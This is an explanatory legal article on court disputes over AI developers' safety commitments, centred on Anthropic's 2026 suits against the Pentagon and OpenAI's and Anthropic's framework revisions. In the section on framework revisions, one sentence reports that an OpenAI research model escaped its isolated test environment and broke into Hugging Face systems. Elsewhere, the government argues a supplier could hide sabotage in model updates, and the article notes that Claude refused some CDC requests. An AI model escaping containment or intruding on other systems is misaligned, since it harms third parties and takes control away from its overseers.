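# Courts as forums for resolving disputes over AI developers' safety commitments

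## What safety commitments are and how they come before a court

A safety commitment is any limit that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) states on how it builds, releases or permits use of its AI, whether in a policy, a contract, a corporate charter or a public pledge. Developers promise, for example, to test a model before releasing it, to hold it back if the tests go badly, or to forbid certain uses of it. Most of these commitments began as voluntary statements. Governments, customers, donors, investors and injured users have since contested them, and some of these disputes have reached American courts. The best-known cases involve two San Francisco companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) twice in 2026, and Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the nonprofit mission it had when he helped found it.

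Before deciding whether an AI developer broke a safety commitment, a court asks whether breaking it would support a legal claim. That depends on where the developer made the commitment, to whom, and how much freedom it kept to change it.

### Five forms of commitment

The most detailed commitments appear in safety frameworks, which set out how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. A current example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model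 with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For "Critical" capability, safeguards must also be in place during development.

A usage policy is a set of contract terms listing what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic recently expanded its policy to cover attempts to find new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, as it announced in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. Because customers accept these terms to use the product, a usage policy is the form of commitment that looks most like an ordinary legal obligation.

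Some developers write a safety mission into their corporate charter, the founding document a company files with a state. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, which has been a public benefit corporation since 2025. The directors of this type of for-profit company must balance profit against a public benefit named in its charter.

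Developers have also made pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test new models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. OpenAI published a progress report that October, which the policy database AGORA summarises in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, and in a later update OpenAI (2025) listed access controls, penetration testing and a bug bounty programme among its security measures. A second set of commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, included a pledge to publish safety frameworks, as OpenAI wrote at the time. Twelve companies had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them on 65 criteria. Neither set of pledges came with a penalty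 or an enforcement body.

Legislatures have begun to write some of these commitments into statute. The leading American example is California's frontier AI law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI noted that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. Each company therefore has a safety framework that is often more ambitious than its compliance documents and is enforced mainly by the company itself.

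| Form | Who can change it | Who has the clearest route to court |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Nobody, on the framework alone; people it misled may have a claim |
| Usage policy in a contract | Both parties, or the developer alone if the contract allows | The developer and the customer |
| Mission in a charter | Directors and owners, under state law; state officials may also have a say | Owners, directors, state attorneys general |
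| Pledge to governments | The developer, by withdrawing | Nobody, on the pledge alone |
| Statutory duty | The legislature | The officials named in the statute |

### How developers revise their own frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read that commitment as implying a pause whenever the safeguards fell behind. The new version omits the commitment language, and Semafor reported the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause.

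Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of what rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals. It will publicly grade its progress toward them, but it expressly says they are not "hard commitments".

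There is a dispute about how firm the old pledge was. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the earlier policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also think that many readers took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. In a lawsuit, the footnote would help Anthropic, while the uncorrected impression would help someone claiming to have been misled.

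Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Customers, regulators and the public have no vote. Anthropic used this procedure four more times by July. The July revision, version 3.4, reduced the group guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on 2 December.

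OpenAI's framework gives its management similar freedom. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI publicly admits the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

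Events in 2026 tested this arrangement. In July, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let some work on Astra continue under stricter isolation. Outsiders could question whether these steps amounted to the promised halt, but under the framework OpenAI's leadership and board decide.

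OpenAI added that it would "evolve" the framework, and on 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each new stage. Training now takes place without an internet connection. The Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, both part of OpenAI's own structure, provide oversight. OpenAI's new rules are tighter, while Anthropic's February revision was in some respects looser, but both companies used the same power to revise their own commitments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had already said it expected its guidelines on safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe) to change.

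A company that drops a promise can still do what it had promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A developer's power to revise its safety commitments weakens an outsider's position in court. Contract law gives little force to a promise that its maker can withdraw at will, and a plaintiff has to measure the developer's conduct against the version in force at the time. But a person who relied on an earlier version while it was in force can still argue that the company deceived them.

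### Three kinds of dispute

One kind of case arises when somebody punishes a developer for keeping its commitment, as in Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon. Anthropic would not lift certain limits on military use of Claude, and the government responded by declaring it a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from covered contracts. In this kind of case the developer is the plaintiff, and the court examines the government's conduct. It may never consider whether the limits were wise, or even whether they bound anyone.

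An outsider can also accuse a developer of breaking a safety commitment. The outsider might be a user harmed by a chatbot, a consumer who bought a product because of its safety claims, or a state attorney general. In these cases, the commitment serves as evidence that the company knew of a danger or said something untrue.

A third group of disputes is between people inside or close to the company. Founders, donors and shareholders argue over what the mission requires and whether those in charge have abandoned it for profit. Musk's suit against OpenAI is the main example. These cases depend on the law of charities and corporations, which gives only a fairly small group of people the right to sue.

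### Courts and deference

The United States has federal and state courts. Federal courts hear cases under the Constitution and federal statutes, suits against the federal government, and disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. A federal case normally begins in a district court and can be appealed to one of thirteen courts of appeals, then to the Supreme Court if the justices agree to hear it. Congress has sent some challenges to government decisions directly to an appeals court. State courts handle most other matters. Contracts, corporate charters, charities and personal injuries are governed mainly by state law, and each state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of that state's law. Federal judges often apply state law too, so a suit over a developer's charter can end up in either system.

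Deference is a court's practice of accepting another body's judgment, within limits, instead of deciding the question itself. Judges defer to company directors who made an informed and disinterested business decision, and to government agencies on questions of fact within their expertise. They defer most to the executive branch on national security. Federal judges now defer much less on the meaning of statutes, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret the law for themselves. A judge who defers and upholds a decision has found only that it was permissible, not that it was correct.

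### The stages of a civil case

Suppose a developer has promised to stop training any model above a certain level of danger, and a member of the public learns that it kept training one. A lawsuit would have to pass through several stages and could end at any of them without a ruling on the promise.

A plaintiff must first have standing, meaning a stake in the dispute that the law recognises. In federal court, under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could redress. Worry about what a model may do is rarely enough. A citizen who sued over such a worry would probably lose at this stage, and the judge would have no reason to consider the developer's safety framework. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

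A plaintiff with a real injury still needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles a person to sue over a given kind of wrong. Contract law mostly protects the parties to the contract, and a policy on a website is usually not a contract with everyone who reads it. Consumer and securities law cover misleading statements, but judges dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or aspirational to support a suit by someone who relied on them. "Safety is our priority" is likely to count as puffery, while a promise to run a named test before release is much less likely to. When a defendant seeks dismissal for lack of a cause of action, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A judge can therefore assume that the developer broke its promise and still dismiss the case because no legal rule lets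 the plaintiff sue over it. A missed filing deadline can also end a case even if the developer broke its promise.

The plaintiff must also choose a court that has authority over both the subject and the defendant. If the plaintiff files in the wrong place, the court will transfer or dismiss the case. Many consumer contracts require private arbitration, in which case an arbitrator decides the dispute, often confidentially, and no judge interprets the commitment.

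Because a full case can take years, plaintiffs often ask early for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are until the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. The judge has to predict the outcome from limited evidence, and if the parties then settle, that prediction is the only ruling they get. A developer might also rewrite its policy while the case is pending and argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Courts are suspicious of defendants who change course merely to escape judgment. A claim for money over past harm survives such a change, but a request for an order about future conduct may not.

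At the merits stage, the court decides who is right. If the material facts are undisputed, the judge can do this by summary judgment, without a trial. Otherwise, a judge or jury hears the evidence. Even at this stage, the court may not rule on the commitment itself, since judges tend to decide no more than they need to. A court might find only that an agency skipped a required step before punishing a developer, or that a plaintiff waited too long to sue.

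Winning does not guarantee a useful remedy. Courts award money more readily than they order a company to run its laboratory in a particular way, because someone would have to supervise the order. If a judge can't see a workable order to make, the judge may dismiss the request without deciding whether the developer broke its promise. A court that rules against a government agency usually sets aside the agency's decision and sends the matter back, and the agency may reach the same result again with better reasons. The parties can settle at any point, typically with no admission by either side.

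The loser can appeal. Appeals judges decide questions of law afresh but give weight to the trial court's findings of fact. They may conclude that the plaintiff never had standing, which would void the whole ruling, including any part about the commitment. In a federal appeals court, a three-judge panel normally hears the case first, and the losing side can ask the full court to rehear it, which is called en banc rehearing. If the dispute ends while the appeal is pending, the appeals court will often void the earlier judgment as well.

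## Anthropic's San Francisco case: was it punished for its speech?

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and other federal agencies in the federal district court in San Francisco on 9 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. The case moved quickly because both sides agreed that Lin could decide it on the written record, as Roger Parloff reported for the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic filed a second case in Washington on 9 March, under a different statute, and lost it in September.

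Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the mostly uncontested history of the dispute.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of War in the court papers) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The relationship went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

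The safety commitment in dispute was Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting AI kill without human control). Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a violation.

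In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

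The disagreement became public in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on 9 January requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject in February.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential to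 national security. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this order barred even a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its own accounting.

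The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation under section 3252 on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### The March injunction

Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Losses on that scale gave Anthropic clear standing to sue. It brought claims under the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people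 harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic filed. She called the government's conduct "Orwellian" and "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) barred the agencies, and anyone acting with them, from implementing or enforcing the measures while the case continued. Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, for an emergency stay. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency stay.

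The injunction only restored the situation as of 27 February, before the president's post. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier if it followed the ordinary rules. The injunction therefore protected Anthropic from the punishment without giving it a contract that included its two prohibitions.

### Testing the retaliation claim

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded in a way that would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. If the plaintiff shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

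On the first element, the government argued that Anthropic had merely taken a position in a contract negotiation, and that talking to the press about the contract did not turn a commercial disagreement into protected speech. Lin rejected this argument, relying partly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated the subjects of union bargaining with a state as matters of great public concern. She found that Anthropic's speech was protected when it explained its prohibitions and the reasons for them, whether in public or privately to the Pentagon.

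The government did not dispute the second element. Lin pointed to Anthropic's expected losses and to a brief from 38 people working on AI, who wrote that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

For the third element, motive, Lin relied largely on the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also suggested retaliation, since the measures came one day after Amodei's public refusal and before anyone had done the formal work needed for a designation.

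The government's best argument, once the burden had shifted, was that a company that refused the contract clause in silence would have posed the same risk. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the government acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. The ultimatum of 24 February also supports this argument, because Hegseth made the designation depend on the clause.

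Lin rejected it for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted it clearances and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers had also asserted that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

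That last inference is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out. But the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, and its main evidence was Michael's memorandum, which complained about the press. The government also argued that if speech had been the problem, the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating after Amodei's statements. Lin instead thought the continuing talks suggested that officials could accept Anthropic's private bargaining position and would have quietly made a deal after punishing it in public.

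### The weaker protection for contractors

The government has more freedom to act against its own employees for what they say than against the general public. The leading case is *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. Under the *Pickering* test, a court weighs the speaker's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this approach to independent contractors. The Pentagon had reason to want this test because it could argue that no military can work with a supplier it distrusts.

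Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. In the earlier cases, governments had acted as customers, for example by ending a contract or refusing to award one. In Anthropic's case, officials had permanently barred the company from every federal agency and told private businesses to stop dealing with it. They had also made a public example of it, which Lin understood as a warning to other AI companies and contractors. She considered these measures an exercise of the government's regulatory power that went well beyond choosing a supplier. The government's lawyer had conceded at the summary judgment hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside contractual relationships, and that the court should consider the measures as a whole. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War summary judgment* (2026), an eyewitness account, dates the hearing to 30 July.

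She applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. The government contended that Anthropic's complaint about a single contract was not a matter of public concern. Lin answered that the company had been discussing how far the government should be able to go in using advanced AI, which was plainly a matter of public concern. She then had to decide whether the government's interests outweighed Anthropic's.

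In this case, the government argued that it had lost trust in Anthropic, citing the usage policy and several incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael also recalled Anthropic saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. He described this as demanding an "approval role" in operations.

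None of this persuaded Lin that Anthropic was likely to interfere with the Pentagon's systems. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The offer to consider exceptions would have relaxed the usage policy, though a commander would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an emergency.

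Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But she quoted the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and found that the measures went far beyond the stated risk. The president's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's covered private business unrelated to the military. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe the risk was real. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had thought, the day after the designation, that a deal was close, and the White House had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

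Because Lin ruled under both tests, an appeals court that thought *Pickering* applied could reverse the First Amendment ruling only if it also disagreed with her on the balance of interests or the government's motive.

### The missing notice

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a company's reputation is enough only if the company also loses something to which it has a legal right. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms, because the government had officially labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She drew on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the federal appeals court in Washington had decided nine days earlier. That court found that the Pentagon had deprived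 a company of a protected interest by putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies".

The government replied that Anthropic's reputation could not have suffered much, because its revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, since the injunction was already protecting the company by then. The government's stronger argument was that Anthropic could respond after the designation. The designation letter gave it thirty days to ask for reconsideration, and it could go to court, as it did. Section 3252 also lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation.

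Courts let the government hold a hearing afterward when it has to act fast, for instance to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The Pentagon had shown no such urgency, and it had given itself up to six months to stop using Claude. It also could not say that secrecy had prevented a warning, because it later filed its entire record on the public docket.

Because the government skipped this step, Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after filing suit. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and a new version goes into use only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it.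 Anthropic could have explained this in a short letter if asked.

The government then changed its explanation. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or cut off access before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

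### The meaning of "supply chain risk"

Lin could have ruled on constitutional grounds alone, but she also decided whether the designation was lawful under section 3252. Congress passed the original version of this law after a 2010 Senate report warned about malicious code and counterfeit parts in military systems. The law allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without the normal procedure for barring a contractor. It covers only the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or degrade it.

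Michael's memorandum treated the usage policy as the risk. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on restrictive terms, and that this met the legal definition. Lin disagreed because the definition is aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly told its customer what it would not agree to.

The government made a better argument in court. It argued that a hostile enough supplier might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way, that it could hide the damage in the next version of its model, and that testing might miss it because large AI models are so opaque. The government's lawyers said that predicting such threats was part of the Pentagon's expertise and deserved the most deferential review. This argument has some merit, since a military cannot be expected to wait for sabotage before it acts.

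The government's argument applied equally to other suppliers. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin noted that many technology suppliers could try to slip something into an update. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Even with maximum deference, Lin found no articulable reason to suspect it of planning sabotage. She reasoned that the limits Congress had written into the law would mean nothing if the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust. She did not rule that an American company can never be an adversary.

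This part of the judgment protects usage policies more directly than the First Amendment part does. A developer that rejected a contract clause without commenting publicly would struggle to claim retaliation for its speech, but it could still argue that stubborn bargaining is not sabotage. But Lin ruled only on what the government may do to a developer that keeps to its usage policies. She did not decide whether Claude was unfit for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, or whether Anthropic was right to prohibit those uses.

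The legality of Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was easier to decide. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban. Its only defence was that the post announcing it had no legal effect, so there was nothing for a court to review. Lin pointed out that Hegseth, as head of the department, had issued the order in unqualified terms, effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

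### The steps the Pentagon skipped

Section 3252 leaves out the usual protections for contractors, but Congress put others in their place. The secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and must tell congressional committees which measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Hegseth signed a statement repeating the statutory words, but Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives anyone had considered, and Hegseth's six identical letters to the committees did not discuss any. One obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to use its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude, with the help Amodei had offered.

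The government's lawyers argued that those powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, when another company buys Claude and builds it into a product for the military. This was probably their best answer, because the Pentagon does not choose its contractors' suppliers directly. But Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with a company the government has barred.

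The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose job was research and engineering, had written it instead while negotiating with Anthropic. Although nobody had amended the regulation, he explained that his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments after a reorganisation in 2025.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was so committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Under the rule Lin applied, an error is harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the outcome. She would not assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with fuller advice, or that Congress would have stayed silent if he had given it the information the law required.

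Lin also held that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for a decision without adequate reasoning. She thought the official reasons were probably a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, and Michael produced the justification the following Monday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to begin a review with a preferred outcome in mind. The agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, whereas Hegseth signed the designation two business days after his post.

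### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that the president's directive violated the separation of powers because he had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The classic precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Lin ruled against Anthropic on this claim. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a plaintiff can't turn an ordinary complaint that the president exceeded his statutory authority into a constitutional claim. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing, and it had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to issue the directive.

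The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had already found that the same directive violated the First Amendment and due process. But because of it, her judgment puts no general limit on a president's power to tell agencies which software to stop using. A future president's order would be much harder to challenge if it had a plausible reason and came without the insults.

Anthropic also brought a separate APA claim that agencies had cut it off without legal authority. Lin ruled for Anthropic against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. She ruled in favour of five others on that claim, among them NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because they had taken only interim steps. Four more had taken no part in the measures, and she entered judgment for them on every claim.

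### What the judgment changed

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out. She set aside the section 3252 designation and sent it back to the Pentagon. She also set aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the steps other agencies had taken under the president's directive.

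The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes, as the appeals judges in Washington had done in *Hesai*. She refused because that case involved only procedural errors, whereas Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition. The government also argued that setting the decisions aside would make an injunction unnecessary. Lin disagreed because, without an injunction, agencies could have gone back to following the president's post. She denied a request for a seven-day pause, noting that the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

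The Pentagon could still replace Claude with another company's AI by lawful means, as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. In early September the Pentagon said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. This did not necessarily defy Lin, because Hegseth had made a separate designation under section 4713, which was not part of her case. The appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The San Francisco judgment therefore mattered most for Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with companies that also supply the military, since it did not bring back the Pentagon as a customer.

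The government's appeal against the March injunction was still pending in October. The Ninth Circuit had paused it in April because the Washington case might narrow the issues, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The court told the government to file a further motion within 21 days after that case was resolved. Anthropic asked the full Washington court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The San Francisco appeal may have little left to decide, because a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction. To overturn the August ruling, the government would have to appeal that judgment too. The Clearinghouse's summary of the San Francisco case, dated 19 October, mentions no such appeal, but the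 usual sixty-day deadline was still a week away.

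## Anthropic's Washington case: deference on national security

Anthropic brought its second case in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under section 4713 as well as section 3252, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review section 4713 decisions. On 8 April 2026 the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that a developer can be a supply chain risk because of the limits it sets on its own model, even if it sets them openly and for good reasons.

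In the court's opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas summarised the requirements of section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of an agency can exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The agency head must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must normally warn the supplier and let it respond beforehand, but can postpone this if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

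### The refusal to suspend the designation

Two days after filing, Anthropic asked for a stay, an order suspending the designation until the court ruled. Judges Katsas, Karen LeCraft Henderson and Neomi Rao denied the request in an unsigned order. They applied the test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which uses much the same factors as the preliminary injunction test. The judges wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which they had found little precedent. They left those questions for later because they thought the balance of harms was enough to decide the request.

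Anthropic said its losses were partly violations of its constitutional rights, but the judges considered them mainly financial. They reasoned that a hearing mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep its contracts, and that the company had not shown it was speaking any less freely during the case. They also questioned the size of the losses. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He had also told employees that people saw the company "as the heroes" and that its app was second in the App Store. Still, the judges accepted that Anthropic might lose a lot of money, especially if other agencies followed the Pentagon. They counted the harm as irreparable because Anthropic could not recover that money from the government even if it won.

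The judges weighed this against the needs of a military at war. They thought a stay would force the Pentagon to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". Anthropic had ruled out uses the Pentagon considered essential, and its updates to Claude came with built-in safeguards. Relations were so bad that Amodei had called some of the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies". The judges described the choice as between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and "judicial management" of how the Pentagon gets vital AI in wartime. They added that they "do not lightly override" the Pentagon's judgments on national security.

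This description favoured the government. A stay would have suspended the designation, but the Pentagon could still have ended its own contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way. It was also in no great hurry to stop using Claude, since its chief information officer had allowed up to 180 days for removal, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges' argument was stronger for other contractors, which could have used a stay to keep building Claude into military systems against the Pentagon's wishes. But the judges did not discuss the designation's effect on other AI developers, who would now have to negotiate their own limits with the Pentagon knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

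The judges did agree to hear the case quickly. They scheduled the argument for 19 May and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Pentagon.

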